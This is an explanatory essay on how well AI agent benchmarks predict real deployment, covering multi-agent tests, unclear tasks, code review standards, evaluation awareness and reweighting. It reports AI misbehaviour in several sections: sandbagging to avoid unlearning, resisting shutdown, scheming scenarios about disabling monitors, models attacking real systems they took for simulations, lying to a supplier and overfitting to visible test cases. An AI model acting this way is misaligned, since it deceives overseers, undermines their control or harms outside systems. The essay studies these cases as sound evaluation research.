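A shop on an ordinary street may also get no customers at all. The Slashdot page links to a report from September 2026 on an AI-run store in San Francisco that had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast. In a simulation, the program sets how many customers arrive. If it is written so that a reasonably priced product will find buyers, the simulation can't show whether an agent would stock a shop that anyone wants to visit.

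### When the experimenter writes the other side

The main reason to leave other people out of a test is that a researcher can then trace each result to the model and easily repeat an episode, as with the logic grid. Project Vend, by contrast, recorded a single run of one shop, and a second attempt would have had different customers, or the same ones with more experience.

The case for including other people and agents in a test is that negotiation, deception and coordination are distinct abilities. A test with a single actor can't measure whether a model keeps a promise or notices that a supplier is lying. If the model will work with customers, a test without them leaves out part of its job.

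Some environments take a middle position by including other parties whose behavior the experimenter has specified. In one task from *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), a model assigns workers to jobs without knowing which jobs the workers prefer or which workers suit each job. After each attempt, it learns about one or more "blocking pairs". For example, suppose Anna packs orders and Ben handles returns, but Anna would rather handle returns and is better suited to it than Ben. Anna and the returns job are then a blocking pair. The model has up to 100 attempts to find an assignment with no such pairs, and one always exists.

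The score is one minus the ratio of blocking pairs in the final assignment to the number expected from a random assignment. A perfect assignment scores 1, and a typical random one scores about 0. Fish and colleagues make the task harder by increasing the number of workers from 10 to 50. Of three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but none came close to a perfect score at the medium and hard levels.

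The workers in this task have preferences but don't act strategically. They never exaggerate a complaint to get a better job, and they never become annoyed at being reassigned repeatedly. This makes it possible to attribute a low score to the model, but it also means that a high score doesn't show the model could manage a team.

Fish and colleagues use a separate test for real interaction between models. Several language-model agents set prices in the same market, and the score measures how far they collude or compete. The score measures a tendency rather than an ability because it has no correct value. Models that placed more weight on future income in another test tended to collude more, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

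*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) keeps a real opponent but controls almost everything else. A program generates new card games with betting, so a model can't have memorised them. Twelve models played 50 of these games against one another in more than 40,000 matches. Each pair played every deal twice, swapping seats in between, so neither had the better cards overall. The models had no memory of earlier deals and didn't know who they were playing.

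In these games, the ranking depended little on the opponent. Of the 47 pairs of models that met, the higher-ranked model won more chips in 41, and the six exceptions could all be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, but its lead over the next three models was too small to be certain. The ranking depended more on how the games were scored, since counting wins instead of chips gave a noticeably different order (a rank correlation of 0.77).

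To find out how much it helps to know the opponent, Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write complete strategies as programs. Other models then played against these programs, sometimes with a description of the strategy and sometimes without. The description was worth about 0.7 chips per game. For five of the games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses, which they scored as 1 and 0:

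| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 come from sampling error. The two stronger models exploited a known strategy almost perfectly, so they scored lower in the hidden version because they didn't know the opponent's strategy. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because a single deal reveals little about how someone plays. Llama's score didn't improve on these five games, which suggests that it had trouble using the description, although the margin of error is wide.

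Shadarevian and colleagues also solved 27 of the games for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Against an opponent that played this way, five of the strongest models broke even on average, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. An equilibrium opponent provides a fixed standard for every model, but it doesn't exploit predictable play. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who notices the habit. The strongest models in *GENSTRAT* also tended to make the same choice every time. The researchers estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this, but their calculation changes one decision at a time and leaves the rest of the model's play at the equilibrium.

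The stable ranking therefore applies to players who meet only once. In the chair example, the supplier needed two orders to learn that model A never compared quotes, but *GENSTRAT*'s players have no later meeting in which to use what they learn about each other. This may be why models that reasoned more about their opponents did not win more chips in the games where the opponent mattered most.

In *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model predicts what others will do instead of playing itself. Three to ten computer-controlled civilisations trade, form alliances and fight in the strategy game Freeciv. The software records each civilisation's hidden traits, such as aggression, which provides a ground truth about character that isn't available for real people. Several of these traits hardly affected behaviour in the original game, so Li and colleagues had to change the software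 before a model could infer them from what the civilisations did.

Researchers can also save a game and continue it with and without a single change, such as a shift in one civilisation's attitude to its neighbour. Eleven models had to predict the difference. A prediction of no effect scores 0, but nine of the models scored below −0.3 in the main setting because they predicted effects that were too large. They revised their forecasts as much after irrelevant changes as after real ones.

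## What changes when it is unclear what the task is or where the test ends?

When a model bargains with suppliers or plays cards against another model, the others' moves are uncertain, but it is clear what counts as winning. The agent in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game also had a clear goal, although it had to discover some of the rules. The mail-order model has neither a stated goal nor a clear end point. If the company is testing it on a copy of the database, the model may not even be able to tell whether the customer exists. Researchers can remove all of this uncertainty from a test, often for good reasons, but most jobs involve dealing with it.

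### A model that failed on purpose

An unclear instruction can make a confused model look like a dangerous one. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Gerson and Aditya describe what they learned from building more than 20 environments for studying why models misbehave. In one, a model takes an arithmetic test before its developer decides whether to deploy it. According to a documentation file, the developer won't deploy a model that scores above 50% and will put it through "unlearning" instead. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100%, but in about 60% of runs it scored 50% or less. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*.

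R1 seemed to be protecting itself. But the prompt also told the model that the testers wanted to find out whether they could deploy it or had to continue training it. R1 often quoted this sentence in its written reasoning and concluded that the testers wanted a low score. A model that wants to avoid unlearning and a model that wants to do as it is told would both get half the answers wrong, so the score can't distinguish them. Gerson and Aditya therefore wrote two versions that were meant to make the testers' wishes clearer:

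| Version | Runs in which R1 scored 50% or less |
|---|---|
| Original | about 60% |
| Sentence removed, file lengthened, warning marked "for devs only" | 6.5% |
| Sentence removed, file lengthened, warning moved to a list of past changes | 4.2% |

The last two figures are close to the rate at which R1 scores that low when it has an incentive to do well. The sandbagging rate of OpenAI's o3 also fell, from 31.6% to 0%. Gerson and Aditya conclude that both models behaved this way entirely because they were confused about what the testers wanted.

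That conclusion is a little too strong, because each new version changed several things at once. The "for devs only" note also told models to ignore the warning, so a model that would otherwise have acted on the threat might have obeyed the note. A longer file could have made the warning less noticeable. A cleaner ablation would leave the file unchanged and add one sentence asking for the highest possible score. Still, R1's reasoning suggests confusion, and a developer who took the original 60% at face value would have worried about the wrong problem.

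Gerson and Aditya give a similar account of a Palisade Research experiment in which models resisted being shut down. The instructions did not make clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers explicitly gave priority to allowing the shutdown, the models stopped resisting.

These experiments help explain behaviour, but they don't show how often a model will misread an ordinary request. Suppose the mail-order company's handbook sends every refund above $50 to a manager, and the manager writes that she would like to see whether the model can get through the month without her. The model might then refuse every refund above $50. A researcher studying its motives should rewrite the manager's message. But a company that wants to know how its customers will fare should leave the message as it is, because managers will keep writing that way. R1's 60%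 isn't an estimate of how often customers would be affected either, since it comes from one unusual prompt, not a sample of real ones.

The post recommends both clear instructions and realistic settings. For much everyday work, a researcher can't have both.

### Short requests and crowded folders

The tasks in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) are closer to ordinary requests. The researchers grouped more than 10 million messages people had sent to AI assistants and had developers build 100 tasks from the common types. In the 90 tasks with a written marking scheme, the median request is only 43 words long but comes with a workspace of 188 files, such as emails, receipts and calendar entries. Some files are out of date or contradict one another.

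A model passes one of these 90 tasks only if it meets every criterion in the marking scheme. Koc and colleagues tested 12 models, each with up to five *harnesses*, the software that lets a model read files and take actions. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%.

In one task, the model has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. An old listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email says it has a private event that evening. Another has two branches, and the available booking is at the more distant one. The models chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152. In 331 attempts, the answer's only fault was not naming the files that settled the budget and the timing.

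These models reasoned correctly about the conflicting records but stopped before they had done everything on the list. They didn't have to guess that the user wanted the file names, because the request asked for them. The harness also seems to have mattered, since this was GPT-6.1 Sol's only mistake in eight of nine attempts with Codex and in one of nine with OpenClaw. The 28.6% pass rate on this task is therefore weak evidence of whether models can plan a dinner, though it may matter to someone who has to check the plan.

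Other criteria depend more on judgement. In a task about a clinic appointment, the model needs a private calendar entry to choose a time but fails if it reveals the entry in its reply. In another task, the plan must make sure someone collects a child from school, and 79.5% of the answers failed this criterion. This counts as a safety criterion, but an answer that forgets the child fails it just as a dangerous plan does. Koc and colleagues found the same problem in six of the ten safety criteria that models failed most often in the public part of the benchmark.

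Trying again helps less than it would if failures were spread evenly across tasks. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times. If it had a 62.5% chance of passing on each attempt at every task, these figures would be about 95% and 24%, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. It failed about a quarter of the tasks on all three attempts. It may have misunderstood those requests in the same way each time, or the marking scheme may have required something it never included.

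The scores also depend on a model judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which was itself one of the models tested. In a sample of 278 decisions on single criteria, its marking matched people's 89.9% of the time. People confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures it reported in that sample. Since one wrong decision can fail a whole task, some of the recorded failures are probably judging errors. When Koc and colleagues had 40 unchanged answers marked repeatedly, six answers passed on some markings and failed on others.

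Even a benchmark based on real requests may have to make them more explicit. Lv, Tan and colleagues (2026) built *RealClawBench* from real sessions between developers and agents, in which much of what the developer wanted was implicit. To score the tasks, they rewrote the requests as instructions that make sense on their own.

### When is a piece of code finished?

In programming, a task usually counts as done when the code passes automatic tests. In its *Research Update* of August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, checked how well this works. It gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent worked without seeing the developers' tests.

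The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then read 15 of its submissions, one per task, and judged that none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix these four, about a third of the time the original work took.

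Four submissions is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing submissions were ready to use, a sample this size would contain none about one time in 16. METR's staff also made the judgements themselves, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addressed most of these weaknesses. Four maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

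So even experts disagree about when work is finished. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when the automatic tests did.

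METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models, since this was the one fault that all four passing submissions shared in the earlier study. But the models were also at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments and revises the work. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It also found signs that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standards than by the tests, but the difference was no longer clear when METR counted only the models that had been the best of their time. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations have since replaced.

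### Writing down what a maintainer expects

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for their own projects. A solution passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would require before accepting it.

The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), focuses on requests that omit details. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, contrasts it with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that specifies which features to leave out, what the hidden tests will check and how many times faster the program must run. A FrontierCode request is more informal, and the agent has to infer the rest from the existing code. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the agent should fix both.

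When the second version appeared in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. On the previous version, 1.1, they had scored 54.6% and 53.3%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and one that passes may still lose points on other criteria, so a model's pass rate is at least as high as its score.

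The drop in scores from one version to the next doesn't isolate the effect of incomplete requests, because the new tasks also involve 67% more files, 89% more lines of code and 43% more essential criteria. An ablation would give the same models the same tasks with every expectation spelled out. A sharp rise in scores would mean the models had trouble inferring what the developer wanted. Otherwise, the difficulty would be the programming itself.

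FrontierCode also treats needing to ask questions as a weakness, since Cognition wants an agent that works without repeated clarifications. That is reasonable for many jobs, but if two developers on a project disagree about what a feature should do, reading the code won't settle it, and a good colleague would ask them.

### Filtering out the unclear tasks

OpenAI had earlier dealt with unclear requests by removing them, as *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. Each task in the original SWE-bench comes from a problem reported to an open-source project, and the tests come from the change that solved it. In one case, a user had noticed that a setting had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. To pass, an agent had to make the program display a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

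OpenAI hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three programmers checked each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them saw a serious fault. The reviewers found 38.3% of the descriptions too vague and thought the tests for 61.1% of the tasks might reject correct solutions. Altogether, 68.3% of the tasks failed the review. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench.

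This made the score a better measure of programming, because a model no longer failed for not guessing the wording of a warning. But real users sent those vague reports, and the projects' developers had to handle them. A developer would probably have replied to the user's question before changing any code. By design, SWE-bench Verified can't show whether a model would do that.

The filter also missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults. Some tests required a function to have a particular name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to three problems when the description covered only one. These tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no prior knowledge of the answers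 could hardly have scored much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the option from a later version of the software. Someone who saw only the result might have thought the model was unusually good at anticipating what users want.

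OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be faulty, while an automated review with a final human check found 200. OpenAI says this is because people wrote the original reports and tests while working together, often over long discussions, and never meant them to be self-contained tasks. It now hopes that experienced developers will write new tasks specifically for testing models. That should make the scoring fairer, but the developers will have to decide how much of the original ambiguity to keep.

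### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

A model may understand the task and know when it is finished, yet be wrong about whether its actions have real consequences. Evaluation awareness is usually a concern because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *It’s hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes an attempt to make tests harder to recognise.

The experiment used scenarios from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. In a typical scenario, the model is given one goal and then finds a company memo that prioritises another. It also learns that a monitoring program will shut it down if it doesn't comply, and that it can edit the file that controls the monitoring. The scenario tests whether the model will switch the monitoring off.

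Claude 3.7 Sonnet read these scenarios and estimated the probability that each was a test. Its estimates ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, while its estimates for real prompts were mostly between 0.10 and 0.35. The model then rewrote the scenarios to remove whatever had made them look like tests, but at first this made no difference. More extensive changes, such as doubling the length, softening the dilemma and adding typos, lowered the estimates to between 0.80 and 0.90. Further rewriting lowered them to about 0.75, but by then the scenarios had changed too much to be useful.

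The model's explanations suggest why this was so difficult. 97% of them mentioned the contradiction between its original instructions and the later ones, and 89% mentioned the threats. When the editor was free to drop the conflict, the judge stopped regarding the scenario as a test. But the researchers couldn't remove the conflict, because it was what they wanted to study.

Readers of the post pointed out weaknesses in the measurement. Models are rarely asked "Is this a test?" outside tests, so the question itself is a clue. One reader who had run similar experiments found that recent Claude models' estimates stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 until a scenario became realistic enough, then dropped suddenly to between 0.1 and 0.3. If that is typical, a fall from 0.95 to 0.83 may be real progress. The experiment also didn't measure whether Claude behaved differently when it suspected a test.

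Some models can even recognise which test they are in. Another reader reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a question about how to stab a balloon as coming from XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether models refuse harmless requests.

Newer models don't seem less able to detect when they are being tested. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of doing so.

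### Real systems that models took for simulated ones

Mistaking a real system for a simulated one can do more damage than the reverse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) analyses four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave them internet access. In one case, a model uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository.

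Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The false information the testers gave them explains part of what happened. However, the models also saw signs that it was false, and a careful person would have stopped to check.

A model may need to stop even if it thinks a system is probably simulated. Suppose that breaking into a simulated system is worth one point and that breaking into a real one does as much harm as losing 1,000 points. If the probability that the system is real is *q*, the model should go ahead only if 1 − *q* is greater than 1,000*q*, or when *q* is below about 0.1%. A model that is 99% sure it is in a simulation should therefore still stop.

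Tests may make this kind of caution less likely. In one of Gerson and Aditya's environments, a model plays a number-guessing game whose source code reveals where the answer is stored. Some models read the answer. Gerson and Aditya doubt that this shows a tendency to cheat, because a model could reasonably assume that such an obvious leak is part of the puzzle. But a model used to finding deliberate clues in tests could make the same assumption about a password someone left in a real company's files.

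### Abilities and conduct

Knowing that it is being tested does little to weaken the evidence that a model has an ability. A model can deliberately fail a logic grid, but solving a new one requires the ability to do so. If a model asks useful questions in ZebraArena and submits the right grid, it was able to do both, whether or not it knew that the scenario was invented.

A failure is evidence of inability only if the model was trying. R1's low arithmetic scores were not evidence that it couldn't do arithmetic. Gerson and Aditya could tell because they also measured how often R1 scored that low when it had an incentive to do well. Other researchers could add the same check. Most puzzle prompts give a model no reason to fail on purpose, so a failure there is more likely to be an ordinary mistake than sandbagging.

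A model's willingness to take risks is harder to judge from a test. GPT 5.2 Pro was cautious in Eleusis, where a wrong guess lost it two points. It might be more cautious with a real experiment, or less cautious if nobody had told it the penalty for a mistake.

This uncertainty weakens conclusions about honesty and obedience most. A model may behave better in a test because it expects someone to read the record, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. When Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier in Vending-Bench, it may have regarded the lie as a move in a game. The lie shows that the model can deceive a supplier, but not how often it would deceive a real one.

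Running the test more times doesn't solve this. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20% of the cases it believes to be real and never in those it believes to be tests. If it recognises a test 95% of the time, it will break the rule in only 1% of test runs (0.05 × 20%). With 10,000 runs, a researcher could measure that 1% precisely, but the rate in deployment could still be 20 times as high.

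## Do results carry over to deployment, and how can that be checked?

Even if a model treats a test exactly like real work, it may do worse in deployment because the tasks differ. Whether a result carries over also depends on whether it is a ranking or a score. Suppose three models solve 90%, 80% and 70% of logic grids, and settle 50%, 40% and 30% of the mail-order company's orders correctly. The grids rank the models correctly, and the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but each grid score overestimates the share of orders the model will settle correctly by 40 percentage points. In other cases, the average score can stay the same while the ranking changes.

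### Scores on different tests rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is the best general evidence that results carry over. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few quantities that account for many correlated scores, to 156 models' results on ten benchmarks and found a single general factor. A company that knows nothing else about two models should therefore expect the one with the higher benchmark scores to do better at the company's own work.

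High correlations across a sample of 156 models can result from large differences between weak and strong ones. They are less helpful for comparing models of similar ability, and a company usually chooses among a few of the strongest. The ten benchmarks may also share features that the company's work lacks, such as a clear task and a fixed end.

Individual models can also be very uneven. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models matrix puzzles, in which a model finds the pattern in a 3 × 3 grid and picks the missing cell from eight options:

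| Model | Puzzles as text | Puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.5% | 49.3% |

Grok 4 Fast, which ran without reasoning, fell from first place to last and did no better than guessing. Qwen3-VL-235B rose from seventh to first. The text and image puzzles were different items, so the format may not explain all of the change, but a general factor would not have predicted these reversals.

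A test that is too easy can't predict differences between models either. In a memory test, ten models searched numbered boxes for hidden tokens and lost points for opening boxes they should have ruled out. With eight boxes, nine of the ten had a perfect score of 1. With 12 boxes and two kinds of token, the same nine scored between 0.54 and 1.

### Cleaner and messier software tasks

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares progress on cleaner and messier tasks. The researchers gave each software or research task one point for every "messiness" factor that applied, out of 16. These factors include whether the environment changes by itself, whether the task uses up a limited resource, and whether an early mistake could do permanent damage. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and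 15.

Models did worse on messier tasks. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points, after allowing for how long the task takes people. But models improved at similar rates on the cleaner and messier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

The trend therefore carried over from cleaner to messier tasks, but the success rate did not. This holds only for tasks with up to 8 messiness points. If each additional point continued to lower the success rate by 8.1 percentage points, a task with 12 would have a success rate about 71 percentage points below that of an average task. Many models' success rates are too low to fall that far. The researchers also warn that they chose factors they expected to be difficult for models at the time, so the measured loss may exaggerate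 the effect of messiness, and other factors may matter more for newer models.

METR summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take people an hour. In a January 2026 note, METR gives several reasons to interpret this figure cautiously. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those for software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also warns that tests with automatic grading tend to overestimate real performance, because developers train models extensively on such tasks. And a company can't automate every task shorter than the horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

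A steady trend in time horizons can also hide uneven progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a horizon from three to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

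METR also checked its benchmark results against five real issues from one of its own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve the issues as the project's maintainers did. The success of the three models tested was consistent with the benchmark results when METR measured difficulty by the contractors' times, but not by the maintainers' times. One issue required simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and the models failed in all of about 30 runs. A company that based its forecast on its own staff's times would have expected the models to succeed easily. Such forecasts therefore depend on whose times they use, though five issues and three models from 2024 are too few to show how often they go wrong.

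### Public and hidden rankings

A competition in industrial maintenance produced both kinds of failure, one in each of its two tracks. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report that 149 teams registered to improve agents for tasks such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. Teams changed how the agent made its plan in the planning track, and how it carried out a given plan in the execution track. The organisers scored each agent on 11 public scenarios, then on 11 hidden ones that involved new types of equipment.

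| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with both scores | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, public rank predicted hidden rank fairly well, but the average score fell by 11 points. In execution, the average hardly changed, but public rank did not predict hidden rank. The public leader fell from 73% to 45%, while two other teams rose from 45% to 64%.

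The correlation of −0.13 is weak evidence because it comes from 13 teams with only five different public scores among them. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a related position paper by Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), gives a 95% interval of about −0.64 to +0.45 and calls the result only suggestive.

The tests were also very short. Each scenario was worth about nine points, and the standard deviation of a team's score from chance alone could be as high as 15 points. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, two tests this noisy would have an expected correlation of only about 0.3, even when measuring exactly the same skill. The low correlation may therefore be due to the short tests and not the new equipment.

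Part of the drop in planning may also be due to chance, because the organisers used each team's best public submission, and the best of several attempts is usually a little lucky. All the teams had to use the same language model, so the competition compared the software around the model rather than different models. Its results therefore don't contradict the general factor, which describes differences between models.

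*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes to rank agents by predictive validity, defined as the correlation between their ranks on a benchmark and their ranks elsewhere. It suggests three tests, each more demanding than the last. In the first, researchers could hold back some scenarios at random. In the second, they could rank agents on some types of equipment and test them on another. In the third, they could reword the requests, rename the machines and add irrelevant details. Failing the first test would be a bad sign, though passing it would mean little. Even a perfect rank correlation would give no information about success rates, as the example of the three models shows.

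Different scoring rules can also make two rankings disagree. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares eight submissions to two benchmarks for making code run faster. The submissions' ranks on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.452, which rose to 0.762 when the researchers rescored one benchmark's results with a rule like the other's. Eight submissions are too few for a precise estimate, but the programs and tasks did not change, so the increase came entirely from the scoring.

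### Agents that pass the examples and fail the rest

The largest gap between known and unseen cases comes from a benchmark in *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents build other agents. Each builder received two example cases and a written description of the agent a customer wanted, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The builder could test its agent on the examples and improve it. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six new cases.

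Eleven of the 50 agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples at the end of development. On the new cases, these 11 averaged 9.9, compared with 11.2 for all 50. The agents that scored high on the examples therefore did no better than the rest on new cases.

The new cases also tested requirements that the description stated but the examples left out. A builder could therefore fail because it had tailored its agent to the examples or because it had neglected the rest of the description. In 58.1% of the runs on new cases that the researchers traced, the agent produced no valid result at all, usually because it crashed or ran out of time.

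Wang and colleagues isolated tailoring better in tasks where the builder had to improve an existing agent and the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. On average, the builders raised scores by 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. In one run, the builder gave its agent ready-made instructions for the visible task types and had it choose among them by keyword. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones. Luck may account for part of the average gap, because the researchers kept the version with the best visible score.

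Giving the builder more examples did not reliably help. Agents for translating PDFs and making presentations did much better when the builder had two examples instead of none, but four examples were no better than two for translation and worse for presentations. Reviewing the code also did little to distinguish agents that scored zero on the new cases from those that scored above zero. Excluding the weakest builder, a model reviewer gave the two groups' code almost the same average score (44.2 and 45.8, respectively).

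These results apply most directly to systems that someone has tuned on the test cases. A company that adjusts its instructions until an agent passes 20 sample orders is in the same position as the builders, and should set aside other orders for a final test. The results apply less directly to a model that solves a newly generated logic grid once, because it has had no chance to adapt to that grid. The individual scores are also imprecise, because most come from a single build. When GPT-5.6 Sol built the same agent three times, the three versions scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

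### Reweighting test results

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask under what assumptions results must carry over. They call this *transportability*, a licence to transfer causal effects found in an experiment to a population where researchers can only observe. They argue that researchers since Campbell and Stanley have mostly listed threats to external validity and rarely stated the assumptions that would justify a transfer, because listing threats looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism of it.

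Their method uses diagrams that mark where two populations differ, and rules for working out whether an effect can be transferred. In the simplest case, the test and deployment differ only in how often each condition occurs. The success rate in deployment is then a weighted average:

P\*(success) = Σ_z P(success | z) × P\*(z)

Here, z is a condition, such as clean or messy records, and Σ_z means summing over all conditions. P(success | z) is the model's success rate in that condition, measured in the test. P\*(z) is the share of deployment cases with that condition, which has to come from the company's own records. The asterisk marks quantities that describe deployment.

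Suppose model A succeeds in 95% of clean cases and 40% of messy ones, and model B in 85% and 60%. If 90% of the company's orders are clean, model A's success rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. The same calculation for other mixes gives:

| Share of clean cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| 67% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 30% | 56.5% | 67.5% |

Model A is better if more than two-thirds of the cases are clean, and model B is better otherwise, so the company can choose between them without knowing the exact share. But it needs a more precise estimate to forecast how many orders will go wrong.

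A benchmark's overall score is also a weighted average whose weights its designers chose. A test with equal numbers of clean and messy cases would rank model B first, even though model B would be the wrong choice for a company with clean records.

The calculation can be imprecise if the test includes few cases of one kind. Suppose a test of 100 cases includes only five messy ones, of which the model solves three. Its success rate in messy cases could plausibly be anything from about 15% to 95%. This uncertainty alone makes the forecast range over about 4 points if 5% of the company's orders are messy, and about 56 points if 70% are.

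### When reweighting fails

The formula can't supply a success rate for a condition nobody has tested. Suppose 70% of orders are clean, 10% are messy, and in the other 20% a colleague edits the record while the model is working. If the test didn't include these edits, model A's overall success rate could be anywhere from 70.5% to 90.5%, and model B's from 65.5% to 85.5%. The ranges overlap too much to show which model would do better, but they do limit how high or low each model's success rate could be.

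A condition may also have a different effect in use than it had in the test. The test's messy cases might contain random misspellings, while the company's contain plausible but outdated emails. If 70% of cases are clean, model A leads model B by 78.5% to 77.5%. But if the real emails lower model A's success in messy cases from 40% to 30%, its overall rate drops to 75.5%, below model B's. Because both kinds of cases are called messy, the company might not notice the difference until it looked at actual cases.

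Conditions can also interact, as noise and change did in the earlier two-by-two example. The formula then works only if z stands for a combination of conditions, such as "noisy and changing", and the researcher has tested that combination, not just noise and change separately.

P\*(z) can also be hard to find. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that writing down a probability distribution doesn't make future users follow it, and that past conversations alone don't determine what people will ask next. The model can also change the mix of cases. If customers see it handle refunds well, they may send it harder requests, and if it enters wrong dates in the database, next month's records will be messier. The share of messy cases then depends on which model the company chose.

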